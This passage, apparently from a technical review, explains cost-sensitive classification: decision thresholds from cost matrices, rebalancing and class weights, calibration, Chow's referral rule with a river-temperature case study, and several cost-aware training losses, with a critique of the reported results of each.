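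The changes to a cost matrix that don't affect a comparison of classifiers don't affect individual decisions either. Elkan makes this point about rescaling all the costs, and Ling and Sheng's *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (2008) makes it about adding a constant to one row. For two classes, these changes reduce the four costs to a single ratio, the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm.

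That freedom weakens one of Elkan's own examples. A well-known German credit dataset assigns a cost of 5 to lending to an applicant who defaults, 1 to refusing one who would have repaid, and 0 to the other two outcomes. Elkan objects that a refused applicant takes no money from the bank, so refusal must cost the same whether or not the applicant would have repaid. A coherent matrix would put both refusals at 0, a loan that defaults at 5 and a loan that is repaid at −1. But this is the original matrix with 1 subtracted from the row of good customers, so both matrices refuse a loan at the same default probability, one in six. The flaw affects only comparisons of total cost between different groups of applicants. Elkan compares four applicants, one for each combination of outcome and decision, with four who all borrow and repay. The bank is 8 units better off with the second group, but the published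 costs differ by only 6.

Costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's card example, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank \$20, refusing a legitimate one loses \$20, approving a legitimate payment of $x$ dollars gains 2% of $x$, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of $x$. Setting the two expected benefits equal gives a threshold of

$$t^*(x) = \frac{20 + 0.02x}{40 + 1.02x}$$

The bank should refuse a \$10 payment when the probability of fraud reaches 40%, a \$100 payment at 15% and a \$1,000 payment at 4%. It can use the same model for all three. A car could likewise use a lower probability threshold for pedestrians at 70 km/h than at 30 km/h, which partly answers the objection that a fixed cost matrix ignores speed.

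### Changing the training set instead of the threshold

Some learning methods output a label without a usable probability, and in effect they have a threshold of 0.5 built in. Elkan proved that changing the mix of training examples can move that threshold. To make a built-in threshold $t_0$ act like a desired threshold $t^*$, multiply the number of harmless examples by

$$\frac{t^*}{1-t^*}\cdot\frac{1-t_0}{t_0}$$

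Lowering the decision threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 by resampling the training set means multiplying the number of harmless examples by $0.01/0.99$, which keeps 1 in 99 of them, and keeping all of the dangerous ones.

Suppose one in 100 images with a certain appearance contains a pedestrian, so the odds are 1 to 99. Discarding 98 of every 99 harmless images raises the odds to 1 to 1, which corresponds to a probability threshold of 0.5. The discarding must be random, because removing mostly night scenes, for example, would also change what the harmless images look like.

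Discarding that much data is wasteful, since a set of 99,000 background images would shrink to 1,000. Giving each harmless example a weight of 1/99 has the same effect on the odds and keeps all the data. Duplicating the dangerous examples 99 times also works in principle, but Ling and Sheng report earlier findings that this led to overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training examples.

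A designer who rebalances the training set should not also lower the threshold. The rebalanced classifier already overstates the odds of a pedestrian by a factor of 99, so a threshold of 0.01 would flag any image with a true pedestrian probability above about 0.01%. That would be appropriate only if a miss were nearly 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

The same arithmetic corrects a classifier for a change in how common a class is. If each class looks the same and only its frequency has changed, the new odds for an image are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old ones. For example, if a classifier trained where 10% of images show pedestrians is used where 1% do, an image it gives a 0.30 probability of showing a pedestrian should now get about 0.04. The threshold stays at 0.01 because the costs haven't changed.

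Elkan nevertheless advised against rebalancing for the two methods the paper examines, Bayesian classifiers and decision trees. A Bayesian classifier models each class separately, so a different class mix changes only its estimate of the base rates. When a decision tree is grown, a different mix has little or no effect on the choice of splits, depending on the splitting criterion. Elkan recommended training on the data as they come and accounting for costs in the decision rule. The analysis did not cover neural networks, and later experiments have tested whether the advice applies to them.

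### Why one weight per class is not enough

Rebalancing gives each class one weight, but a cost matrix usually contains more information than these weights can represent. With three classes, there are six kinds of error. Only relative values matter, so the cost matrix has five free numbers and the class weights have two. For the 43 types of traffic sign in the German dataset, the matrix has 1,805 free numbers and the class weights have 42.

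Zhou and Liu (2006), in *On Multi-Class Cost-Sensitive Learning*, turned this mismatch into a test. For any two classes taken alone, Elkan's theorem fixes the right ratio of weights:

$$\frac{w_i}{w_j} = \frac{L_{ij}}{L_{ji}}$$

Three weights can satisfy all these ratios only if the ratios are consistent, and in the road matrix they aren't. Pedestrians should have 10 times the weight of vehicles (10/1), and vehicles 30 times the weight of background (30/1). Together, these ratios give pedestrians 300 times the weight of background, but comparing pedestrians with background directly gives 100 times.

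Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for class weights to work. If the cost of mistaking a vehicle for background is lowered from 30 to 10, weights of 100, 10 and 1 meet every pairwise condition. Suppose an image then has probabilities of 0.005 for pedestrian, 0.065 for vehicle and 0.93 for background. The weighted values are 0.50, 0.65 and 0.93, so a weighted classifier picks background. But the expected costs of choosing each label are 0.995, 0.98 and 1.15, so vehicle has the lowest expected cost and background the highest. The pairwise ratios leave out what happens when the truth is the third class. If the image really shows a pedestrian, "vehicle" costs 10 and "background" costs 100, and a single weight on the pedestrian class can't represent that difference.

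*An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning Using the RPART Routines* (Therneau and Atkinson, 2019), the manual for a widely used decision-tree program, gives the exact condition under which class weights reproduce a cost matrix. All the errors in each row must have the same cost, so that the harm depends only on the case's true class. Two-class problems always meet this condition because each row has only one error. For other matrices, the program approximates the costs by weighting each class by the sum of the costs in its row.

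Zhou and Liu tested that approximation on 20 datasets, using decision trees and randomly generated costs. When the costs failed their consistency test, summed weights significantly lowered the total cost on only 7 of the 20, compared with a tree trained without costs. Splitting the problem into pairs of classes, weighting each pair correctly and combining the resulting classifiers by vote lowered the total cost on 17 datasets and raised it on one. The minimum-expected-cost rule avoids this problem because it uses every entry of the matrix, but it needs sufficiently accurate probability estimates.

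### What wrong probabilities cost

A threshold of 0.01 requires a classifier to estimate small probabilities accurately. Baygin and colleagues doubled the logits without changing accuracy, because at a threshold of 0.5 only the sign of a two-class logit matters. At 0.01 the same doubling is dangerous because it squares the odds. An image whose true pedestrian probability is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, gets predicted odds of 1 to 361, a probability of about 0.3%, and the rule labels it background.

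This overconfident model's predicted probability reaches 1% only when the true probability is about 9%. The designer wanted a miss to count 99 times as much as a false alarm, but the system behaves as if it counted 10 times as much. Underconfidence, which Hekler and colleagues found in recent image models, causes the opposite problem. If the logits are half what they should be, the rule flags every case with a true probability above 0.01%, and the false alarms may lead somebody to switch the system off.

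Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, worked out what such errors cost in two-class problems. Collect all the images with the same stated probability, and let $q$ be the fraction that are really dangerous. With free correct answers, the average extra cost of miscalibration for these images is

$$(c_{FP} + c_{FN})\,\lvert q - t^* \rvert$$

if the wrong probability puts them on the wrong side of the threshold, and zero if it doesn't. For the images above with a true probability of 5%, the extra cost is 100 × 0.04, or 4 units each. That matches a direct calculation, since calling them background costs 4.95 and flagging them costs 0.95.

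The formula shows why the usual calibration error is a poor guide to decisions. If the threshold is 0.01, a model's probabilities can be badly wrong between 0.3 and 0.9 without adding any misclassification cost, while a small error near 0.01 can add a lot. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested this on hate-speech detection, with six pretrained models, 14 datasets and thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. Their estimate of the extra cost explained most of the variation in how much recalibration helped ($r^2 = 0.88$), while standard calibration errors explained very little.

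A designer can either recalibrate the probabilities or move the threshold. Both repairs lead to the same decisions, provided the true frequency never falls as the stated probability rises. For the model with doubled logits, the moved threshold would be about 0.0001. Elkan recommended setting the threshold by experiment for naive Bayes classifiers, which often rank examples well but tend to give probabilities that are too extreme. Both repairs need labelled data near the threshold, and at 0.01 they need a lot. If ten of 1,000 images with a stated probability of 0.01 turn out to contain pedestrians, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

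Calibration also leaves a problem that no threshold can fix. Suppose a model assigns a pedestrian probability of 0.005 to each image in a group, and 0.5% of them contain pedestrians. The model is calibrated, and the rule labels them all background. But the group might consist of nine clear daylight scenes for every dark one, with no pedestrians in the daylight scenes and a 5% chance of one in each dark scene. The car should then brake for every dark scene. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the spread of true probabilities within such a group grouping loss, and show that it is most harmful when the group's average is near the threshold. Reducing it requires giving the model more information or training it further. In their experiments, fine-tuning the network's last layer helped more than recalibration alone, and more elaborate recalibration methods did no better than the simplest one.

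### Referring a case to a person

The classifier could also refer a case to someone else instead of choosing a label, which adds one column to the cost matrix. If a referral costs $c_h$ whatever the true class, the classifier should refer a case whenever every label has an expected cost above $c_h$. C. K. Chow published this rule, now called Chow's rule, in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970).

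When both kinds of error cost 1, the rule has a simple form, which *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out. Label the case dangerous if $p > 1 - c_h$, label it harmless if $p < c_h$, and refer it otherwise. With a referral cost of 0.2, the band for referral runs from 0.2 to 0.8. With unequal costs the band is lopsided:

$$\frac{c_h}{c_{FN}} < p < 1 - \frac{c_h}{c_{FP}}$$

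If a miss costs 100, a false alarm 3 and a referral 1, the classifier refers everything between 0.01 and 0.67.

*What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) requires a referral to cost more than a correct answer and less than an error. A referral that meets this requirement may still never be worth using. For example, if both errors cost 1 and correct answers cost 0, choosing the better label has an expected cost of at most 0.5, so a referral that costs 0.7 is always worse.

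The formula assumes that the person is right. Uber's test car in Tempe relied on a human operator for emergencies, and the operator was looking down. A more realistic version comes from Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*. If the reviewer is right with probability $a$, a referral costs

$$c_h + (1-a)\,\bigl[p\,c_{FN} + (1-p)\,c_{FP}\bigr]$$

Suppose a missed danger costs 100, a false alarm 3 and a referral 1. For a case with a 5% chance of being dangerous, the expected cost is 5 if it is labelled harmless and 2.85 if it is labelled dangerous. Referring it costs 1 if the reviewer is always right, 1.39 if the reviewer is right 95% of the time and 3.36 if the reviewer is right 70% of the time. With the 70% reviewer, labelling the case dangerous without review has a lower expected cost than referring it. These figures are also based on reviewers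 making errors at random, but in practice they probably struggle with many of the same cases as the classifier.

### A test on the Columbia River

Yu and colleagues tried these rules on a river-management problem. Water above 18°C can harm migrating salmon, and their classifier uses weather and river-flow records to estimate whether the Columbia River at The Dalles, Oregon, is above that temperature on a given day. They trained it on data from before 2011 and tested it on 1,208 days from 2015 onwards, and it classified 92.7% of those days correctly. They used the costs of 100, 3 and 1 given above, which they chose for illustration, and their main comparison used a simulated reviewer who never made a mistake.

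| Policy | Days referred | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | 31% | 0.416 |
| Learned estimate of the classifier's errors | 44% | 0.567 |
| Automatic cost-based threshold | 0% | 0.596 |
| Refer every day | 100% | 1.000 |

Chow's rule cost 30% less than the automatic threshold. That difference is less reliable than it looks, because it totals only about 217 units over the whole test, roughly the cost of two missed days. Most of the cost of Chow's rule, 0.31 of 0.416, was reviewers' time.

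The learned estimate comes from a separate small model that predicts when the classifier will be wrong, using signals such as disagreement within the classifier's ensemble and distance from the training data. It ranked errors slightly better than the classifier's own confidence, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.889 against 0.869, but its decisions had a higher cost. At these costs, the model has to distinguish a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk, but it was trained on only 1,195 days, and the classifier was wrong on about 8% of them. As a result, it referred many more days than Chow's rule did.

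The ranking of the two policies depended on calibration. Yu and colleagues built a deliberately overconfident classifier as a control. With it, Chow's rule had a cost of 1.478 per day, well above the cost of referring everything, while the learned estimate had a cost of 0.566. The learned estimate also beat Chow's rule on six of 12 ordinary classifiers, but so did simply recalibrating the classifier's confidence according to the label it had predicted. The extra signals did not clearly reduce the cost further on average. On this evidence, a designer whose probabilities are poorly calibrated should recalibrate them before building a second model to check the first.

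The results also changed with less accurate reviewers. When the reviewer was right 70% of the time, the policy based on the learned estimate cost 1.994 per day if it assumed a perfect reviewer and 1.563 if it allowed for mistakes. Both are far above the automatic threshold's 0.596. This is partly because the study's referral policies could only refer a day or accept the classifier's label at a threshold of 0.5. They could not automatically raise an alarm at a probability of 5%, though doing so often costs least when the reviewer is poor.

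Chow's rule performed poorly when Yu and colleagues applied the classifier to ten other river stations without retraining it. Error rates there ran from 34% to 83%, yet the rule referred only 8% to 36% of days, because the classifier remained confident on rivers outside its training data. The rule did not have the lowest cost at any station. A check on whether the inputs resembled the training data flagged every day at every station, so the policy built on it referred everything, at a cost of 1 per day. This was the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, but only with a perfect reviewer who had unlimited time. When every policy had to refer exactly half the days to a reviewer who was right 95% of the time, the learned estimate with this check cost 1.773 per day, Chow's rule 1.778 and no referral at all 1.865. The check could detect that the inputs were unlike the training data, but neither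 policy could reliably identify the days on which the classifier was wrong.

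## Penalising particular confusions in the training loss

A decision rule can only use the probabilities that the trained classifier supplies. A designer can instead include penalties for particular confusions in the training loss, so that they influence what the network learns.

The two outputs for a pedestrian image that both had a cross-entropy of 1.61 are a good test of losses that penalise particular confusions. Both give pedestrian a probability of 0.2, but the first gives 0.7 to vehicle and 0.1 to background, and the second swaps these two values. With illustrative costs of 10 for mistaking a pedestrian for a vehicle and 100 for mistaking one for background, the loss should be much higher for the second output. In the formulas below, $i$ is the true class, $y$ is its one-hot label and $L_{ik}$ is the cost of predicting class $k$.

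### One weight per class

Class-weighted cross-entropy multiplies the loss of every example by a weight for its true class:

$$\ell = -w_i \log p_i, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j} = w_i\,(p_j - y_j)$$

If pedestrians have a weight of 100, the loss is 161 for both outputs. Pedestrian images now have more influence on training, but the loss still doesn't depend on which wrong class holds the remaining probability.

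Weighting the loss also means that the outputs no longer estimate the true class probabilities. Suppose images of a certain kind have true probabilities of 0.03 for pedestrian, 0.07 for vehicle and 0.90 for background, and the weights are 100, 10 and 1. The expected loss is lowest when each output is proportional to the weight times the true probability, which gives 0.65, 0.15 and 0.20. Weighting therefore adds $\log w_k$ to the logit of class $k$. *VX-One* (2026), which describes a real-time classifier for perimeter triage, subtracts these terms when the classifier runs so that its probabilities are not distorted. It uses no weights in its yes-or-no loss, because temperature scaling only divides the logits and so can't remove a constant offset.

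With only two classes, class weights can represent any costs. *The Real-World-Weight Cross-Entropy Loss Function* (Ho and Wookey, 2020) tested the two-class case on 100 datasets built from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In each dataset, one digit made up about 1% of the images and stood for a rare disease. A miss cost \$2,000 and a false alarm cost \$100.

| Training and decision rule | Misses | False alarms | Cost per image |
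|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, threshold of 0.5 | 45.4 | 12.7 | \$5.78 |
| Cross-entropy, threshold chosen for best F1 | 31.7 | 20.3 | \$4.11 |
| Weighted cross-entropy | 16.1 | 127.2 | \$2.81 |

The weighted networks had the lowest cost, but they were compared with weak baselines. The F1 score doesn't depend on the two costs, which imply a threshold of 100/2,100, or about 0.05. Ho and Wookey didn't try that threshold. Their experiment shows that using the costs is better than ignoring them, but not that the costs need to be in the loss.

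### A penalty on the current prediction

*Risk-Calibrated Learning* weights each example by the confusion the model is making at that moment. If $\hat y$ is the class the model currently predicts, then

$$\ell = -M_{i\hat y} \log p_i, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j} = M_{i\hat y}\,(p_j - y_j)$$

where $M$ is a table of multipliers, with 1 for correct predictions. If the multipliers are 10 for mistaking a pedestrian for a vehicle and 100 for mistaking one for background, the loss is 16.1 for the first output and 161 for the second.

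This loss distinguishes the two outputs, but the penalty changes only the size of each output's gradient, not its direction. The gradients for the pedestrian, vehicle and background logits are (−8, 7, 1) for the first output and (−80, 10, 70) for the second, each a constant multiple of the cross-entropy gradient. For the second output, training pushes background down seven times as hard as vehicle, just as cross-entropy would. The penalties affect the overall direction of a training step only by giving some images in the batch more influence than others.

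The loss also jumps when the predicted class changes. If vehicle has a probability of 0.41 and background 0.39, the model predicts vehicle and the loss is 16.1. If the two probabilities are swapped, the model predicts background and the loss is 161. The gradient does not reflect this jump because it is computed with the multiplier held constant.

Suppose that, in a two-class problem, a miss has a multiplier of 20 and a false alarm 5, and a fraction $q$ of a group of similar-looking lesions is malignant. While the model classifies the group as benign, each malignant lesion has a weight of 20 and each benign one a weight of 1. Training then raises the predicted probability of malignancy if $20q > 1-q$, that is, if $q$ is above about 5%. Once the model classifies the group as malignant, the weights change to 1 and 5, and training lowers the probability if $q < 5(1-q)$, that is, if $q$ is below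 about 83%. For any group with $q$ between these two values, training pushes the probability towards 0.5 from either side.

With costs of 20 and 5, a classifier should flag any group in which more than 20% of lesions are malignant. A model trained with this loss can instead give nearly the same output for a group at 6% and a group at 80%, with neither clearly assigned to one label. Real networks share parameters across images and can memorise their training sets, so they won't follow this calculation exactly. But the calculation is a reason to doubt that the multipliers work like entries in a cost matrix, and to distrust the probabilities such a model produces.

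### Risk-Calibrated Learning on medical images

*Risk-Calibrated Learning* tested its loss on images of the brain, skin lesions (ISIC 2018), breast tissue (BreaKHis) and prostate tissue (SICAPv2). Each dataset has four to eight classes, which the paper sorts into a benign and a malignant group. In its main setting, confusions within a group have a multiplier of 1, false alarms 5 and misses 20. The paper used the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B16. It mainly compared its loss with focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the model already classifies confidently.

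| Dataset and network | Miss rate, focal loss | Miss rate, new loss | Accuracy, focal loss | Accuracy, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Brain, ViT-B16 | 0.20% | 0.10% | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| Breast, ResNet-50 | 2.95% | 2.36% | 53.8% | 56.0% |
| Breast, ViT-B16 | 0.89% | 0.59% | 54.8% | 47.8% |
| Prostate, ResNet-50 | 9.07% | 6.23% | 63.6% | 69.3% |
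| Prostate, ViT-B16 | 10.69% | 0.81% | 71.1% | 57.8% |
| Skin, ResNet-50 | 39.41% | 18.24% | 80.9% | 76.1% |
| Skin, ViT-B16 | 43.32% | 24.10% | 76.3% | 69.0% |

The miss rate fell in every row where it wasn't already zero. Some of these changes probably involve very few images. The breast-tissue rates for ResNet-50 match 10 and 8 misses among 339 malignant images, and the halving on brain scans looks like a drop from two misses to one.

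The skin-lesion result is based on more data. With ResNet-50, replacing focal loss with the new loss cut misses from 121 to 56 and raised false alarms from 176 to 252, little more than one extra false alarm for each miss avoided. Confusions within a group fell from 113 to 109. But these counts don't match the reported accuracies. They add up to 410 errors with focal loss and 417 with the new loss, which would leave accuracy almost unchanged, whereas the paper reports a drop of nearly five percentage points. If the accuracies are right, avoiding those misses added more errors of other kinds than the counts suggest.

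The paper's headline figure is a 92.4% reduction in misses, from the vision transformer on prostate tissue. Its accuracy there fell from 71.1% to 57.8%, and its macro-F1, the average F1 score across classes, fell from 0.666 to 0.436. A model can avoid nearly all misses by labelling most tissue cancerous, and the paper gives no false-alarm count for this dataset. The paper suggests that transformers may adapt better to such penalties because they process the whole image at once. But the transformer lost accuracy on all four datasets, while ResNet-50 gained on two, so the transformer may instead have shifted further towards the malignant labels.

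The paper compared more losses and penalties on skin lesions with ResNet-50:

| Loss | Miss rate | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Focal loss | 39.41% | 0.692 |
| Cross-entropy | 39.09% | 0.649 |
| Cross-entropy with label smoothing | 38.44% | 0.669 |
| Multipliers of 10 for false alarms and 10 for misses | 32.57% | 0.650 |
| Cross-entropy weighted by class rarity | 25.73% | 0.633 |
| Multipliers of 5 and 20 | 18.24% | 0.595 |
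| Multipliers of 1 and 20 | 3.58% | 0.455 |

Label smoothing moves a little of each label's probability to the other classes. This reduces overconfidence, but it had almost no effect on misses. The loss in the last row penalises only misses. It produced by far the lowest miss rate, because the model learned to classify most lesions as malignant.

In this table a lower miss rate almost always comes with a lower macro-F1. Gradually lowering a single model's threshold for calling a lesion malignant would produce much the same pattern, but the paper didn't adjust any baseline's decision rule for the costs. A fair comparison would have added up the cross-entropy model's probabilities for the three malignant classes, lowered the threshold until false alarms reached 252, and counted the remaining misses. The class weights don't provide this comparison either, because the paper set them by how rare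 each class is, not by how harmful it is to miss. On this evidence, the multipliers move the operating point, but they may not improve on what a different threshold would achieve.

### Expected cost as a loss

A more direct approach is to train on the expected cost of a random prediction drawn from the model's own probabilities:

$$\ell = \sum_k L_{ik}\,p_k, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j} = p_j\Bigl(L_{ij} - \sum_k L_{ik}\,p_k\Bigr)$$

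The gradient follows from the derivative of the softmax, which is $p_k(1-p_k)$ with respect to a class's own logit and $-p_k p_j$ with respect to any other. The sum inside the brackets is the mean cost at the current probabilities. Training therefore raises the logit of a class whose cost is below this mean and lowers the logit of a class whose cost is above it.

The loss is 17 for the first output (0.7 × 10 + 0.1 × 100) and 71 for the second. For the first output, the logit gradients are −3.4 for pedestrian, −4.9 for vehicle and 8.3 for background. The image shows a pedestrian, but training would raise the vehicle logit because its cost of 10 is below the mean cost of 17. Cross-entropy would lower the vehicle logit the most. Training on expected cost reduces the most harmful mistake first, and lowers the vehicle logit only once the mean cost is below 10.

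The drawback is the factor $p_j$ in the gradient. If the model gives pedestrian a probability of 0.001, vehicle 0.001 and background 0.998, the loss is close to its maximum of 100, but the gradient for pedestrian is only −0.1. The gradient for background is also small, at 0.19, because the mean cost is nearly the same as the cost of background. Training therefore does little to correct the model when it is confidently wrong. Cui, Long and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* that confident mistakes are especially risky because a classifier's confidence influences treatment and other decisions.

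A model trained to minimise expected cost also doesn't learn to estimate probabilities. For the earlier images with true probabilities of 0.03, 0.07 and 0.90, the three labels have expected costs of 0.97, 1.20 and 5.10. The expected loss is an average of these costs, weighted by the model's outputs, so it is lowest when the model puts all its probability on pedestrian. The minimum-expected-cost rule would choose the same label, but a designer can't recover the true 3% probability of a pedestrian from an output of 1, and would have to retrain the model if the costs changed.

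### Logarithmic penalties

Resheff, Mandelbaum and Weinshall (2017), in *Every Untrue Label is Untrue in its Own Way*, call expected cost the bilinear loss and propose a logarithmic version alongside it:

$$\ell = -\sum_k L_{ik}\log(1-p_k), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j} = p_j\Bigl(\frac{L_{ij}}{1-p_j} - \sum_k \frac{L_{ik}\,p_k}{1-p_k}\Bigr)$$

The penalty for a wrong class is close to $L_{ik}\,p_k$ when its probability is small and grows without limit as its probability approaches 1. The loss is 22.6 for the first output and 121.5 for the second. Unlike expected cost, it depends on how the model divides probability between equally costly mistakes. If two wrong classes each cost 1, expected cost is 0.8 whether one has probability 0.8 and the other 0, or each has probability 0.4. The log-bilinear loss is 1.61 in the first case and 1.02 in the second, so it mainly discourages confident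 mistakes.

The difference matters most when the model is badly wrong. The table below shows how strongly each loss pushes up the pedestrian logit, with the rest of the probability split evenly between pedestrian and vehicle. The losses have different scales, so only values in the same column are comparable.

| Probability given to background | Cross-entropy | Expected cost | Log-bilinear |
|---|---|---|---|
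| 0.70 | 0.85 | 10.7 | 35 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 4.5 | 45 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 50 |

The log-bilinear push doesn't fade, but in the last rows it raises vehicle almost exactly as strongly as pedestrian, because moving probability to any less heavily penalised class reduces the penalty. Resheff and colleagues therefore combine each penalty with cross-entropy, which favours the true class, using weights of $\lambda$ for the penalty and $1-\lambda$ for cross-entropy.

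The first experiments tested whether the losses could keep errors out of chosen cells of the confusion matrix. They penalised only 10 to 50 of the 90 possible confusions, picked at random, and used 3,600 small networks trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. At intermediate values of $\lambda$, the expected-cost loss sharply reduced errors in the chosen cells with little change in total error. The log-bilinear loss also reduced them, but raised total error more. At $\lambda = 0.99$, the expected-cost loss left the fewest errors in the chosen cells but produced markedly worse classifiers.

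A second test used CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 broader groups such as reptiles and insects. A mistake within the right group cost 1 and any other mistake cost 5. These are the results for expected cost:

| Share of the penalty, $\lambda$ | Total error | Errors in the wrong group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.36% | 25.45% |
| 0.50 | 36.93% | 24.01% |
| 0.75 | 38.33% | 24.52% |
| 0.95 | 44.57% | 28.82% |

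A moderate penalty slightly reduced both kinds of error. When the penalty made up too much of the loss, even the errors it targets became more common than without it. The fading gradient may explain this, because at $\lambda = 0.95$ little cross-entropy remains to correct confident mistakes.

Resheff and colleagues argue that costs can't be left until after training when there are many classes, because there is no longer a single threshold to choose. But the minimum-expected-cost rule is applied after training and works with any number of classes, and they didn't compare their losses with it. They also argue that costs in the loss could lead the network to learn more useful features, which a decision rule can't do.

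Ho and Wookey's loss for more than two classes combines the same two ingredients:

$$\ell = -w_i\log p_i - \sum_{k\ne i} L_{ik}\log(1-p_k)$$

To test it, they trained 90 pairs of networks on MNIST, one pair for each way of mistaking one digit for another. One network in each pair used ordinary cross-entropy, and the other added a penalty of 19 for the chosen confusion to the ordinary weight of 1, to represent a cost of 20. On average, the penalty cut the chosen confusion from 6.67 to 2.57 cases and raised total error from 3.56% to 3.62%. On a test set of about 17,500 images, that is four fewer of the chosen errors and about fifteen more of other kinds. At a cost ratio of 20, average cost fell by 9%. As in the two-class test, the ordinary networks had no decision rule based on the costs.

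### An ordinal loss for eye disease

Dvora and colleagues use a loss of this form for classes with a natural order, such as the five grades of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Their penalties grow with the distance between the true and predicted grades. In the asymmetric version, the penalty for overestimating the disease by one, two, three or four grades is 4, 6, 8 or 10, and the penalty for underestimating it is 8, 12, 16 or 20. They divide all the penalties by 20 before putting them into the loss and give the true class a weight of 1.

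They trained three networks on 3,662 photographs of retinas, using five-fold cross-validation, which holds out a different fifth of the images each time. The table shows the average asymmetric cost per image for their loss and three of the six alternatives. One alternative is cross-entropy with softened labels, which assign some of the probability to neighbouring grades. Another is an earlier ordinal loss whose penalties, like expected cost, grow linearly with the probability of each wrong class.

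| Network | Ordinal cross-entropy | Cross-entropy | Softened labels | Linear penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 1.755 | 1.883 | 1.742 | 2.111 |
| InceptionV3 | 1.860 | 1.900 | 1.917 | 2.623 |
| VGG19 | 2.054 | 2.068 | 2.246 | 3.518 |

The new loss had a lower cost than cross-entropy on all three networks, by 6.8%, 2.1% and 0.7%. The smallest difference amounts to about six one-grade underestimates in the whole dataset, and Dvora and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between folds. On DenseNet121, softened labels did slightly better than the new loss, although that method doesn't account for the higher cost of underestimation. When the costs were symmetric, ordinary cross-entropy beat the new loss on InceptionV3. The linear penalties did much worse than cross-entropy throughout, which is consistent with the problem of fading gradients.

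The gains may be small partly because of how the costs are scaled. Suppose an image certainly shows one of two neighbouring grades. The probability of the wrong grade is then one minus that of the right one, so the two logarithms in the loss are the same and their weights add up. The total weight is 1.4 for an image of the more severe grade and 1.2 for one of the milder grade. A well-trained model will therefore predict the severe grade when its true probability exceeds 1.2/2.6, or 46%. Under the cost matrix, the threshold would be 4/12, or 33%. Most of the asymmetry disappears because the weight of 1 on the true class is much larger than the 0.4 and 0.2 that the costs add.

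When Dvora and colleagues set that weight to zero, leaving only the log-bilinear part, average cost rose by 14.7% with asymmetric costs and by 13.1% with symmetric ones. The penalties alone discourage some grades but don't favour the true grade over other lightly penalised ones. They also evaluated the cross-entropy networks without adjusting the networks' decisions for the costs, so the comparison has the same gap as the one in *Risk-Calibrated Learning*.

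### A loss that leads to the lowest expected cost

The mixed losses have no general guarantee of leading to the decisions that the cost matrix calls for. Rangwani, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Cost-Sensitive Self-Training for Optimizing Non-Decomposable Metrics*, use a loss that does. It works with a gain matrix $G$, whose entry $G_{ij}$ is the reward for predicting class $j$ when the truth is $i$. Adding a constant to a row doesn't change the best decisions, so a cost matrix becomes a gain matrix when each cost is subtracted from the highest cost in its row. The road matrix gives:

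| True class | Predict pedestrian | Predict vehicle | Predict background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Vehicle | 29 | 30 | 0 |
| Background | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The next step splits $G$ into two factors, $G = MD$. $D$ holds the diagonal of $G$, here 100, 30 and 1, and $M$ is what remains after dividing each column by its diagonal entry. The loss applies $D$ to the probabilities and $M$ to the logarithms:

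$$\ell = -\sum_k M_{ik}\log u_k, \qquad u_k = \frac{p_k/D_{kk}}{\sum_j p_j/D_{jj}}$$

Dividing the probabilities by $D$ is the same as subtracting $\log D_{kk}$ from each logit, a step called logit adjustment. The entries of $M$ reweight the classes as in weighted cross-entropy, except that an image can have a positive weight for several classes.

Rangwani and colleagues rely on a proof by Narasimhan and Menon that this combination leads to the best classifier for $G$. The main idea takes only a few lines. Let $q_i$ be the true probability of class $i$ for some kind of image. The expected loss is $-\sum_k \bigl(\sum_i q_i M_{ik}\bigr)\log u_k$, which is lowest when $u_k$ is proportional to $\sum_i q_i M_{ik}$. Multiplying by $D_{kk}$ to get back to the model's own outputs gives

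$$p_k \propto \sum_i q_i M_{ik} D_{kk} = \sum_i q_i G_{ik}$$

which is the expected gain from predicting class $k$. Picking the largest output therefore picks the label with the highest expected gain, or equivalently the lowest expected cost. A method with this property is consistent, meaning that it reaches the best possible classifier for its objective as data grow without limit. (The paper calls the loss "calibrated", in a different sense from calibrated probabilities.)

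For the images with true probabilities of 0.03, 0.07 and 0.90, the expected gains are 5.03, 4.80 and 0.90. The ideal outputs are 0.47, 0.45 and 0.08, so the model picks pedestrian, as the minimum-expected-cost rule does.

The gradient with respect to logit $j$ is $u_j\sum_k M_{ik} - M_{ij}$. For pedestrian images, the entries of $M$ are 1, 3 and 0, so the loss is 9.2 for the first output and 21.9 for the second. The gradients for the first output are −0.94, −2.26 and 3.19. They approach −1, −3 and 4 as the model becomes certain of background, so they neither vanish nor explode.

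Training on a pedestrian image raises the vehicle output more strongly than the pedestrian output because of the penalties assigned to each confusion. Even if an image certainly shows a pedestrian, the ideal outputs are 0.53 for pedestrian and 0.47 for vehicle, because predicting vehicle yields 90% of the gain. With limited data, a small error in the outputs could change the prediction to vehicle, which is the less serious confusion. It would take a much larger error to change it to background, which is the more serious one.

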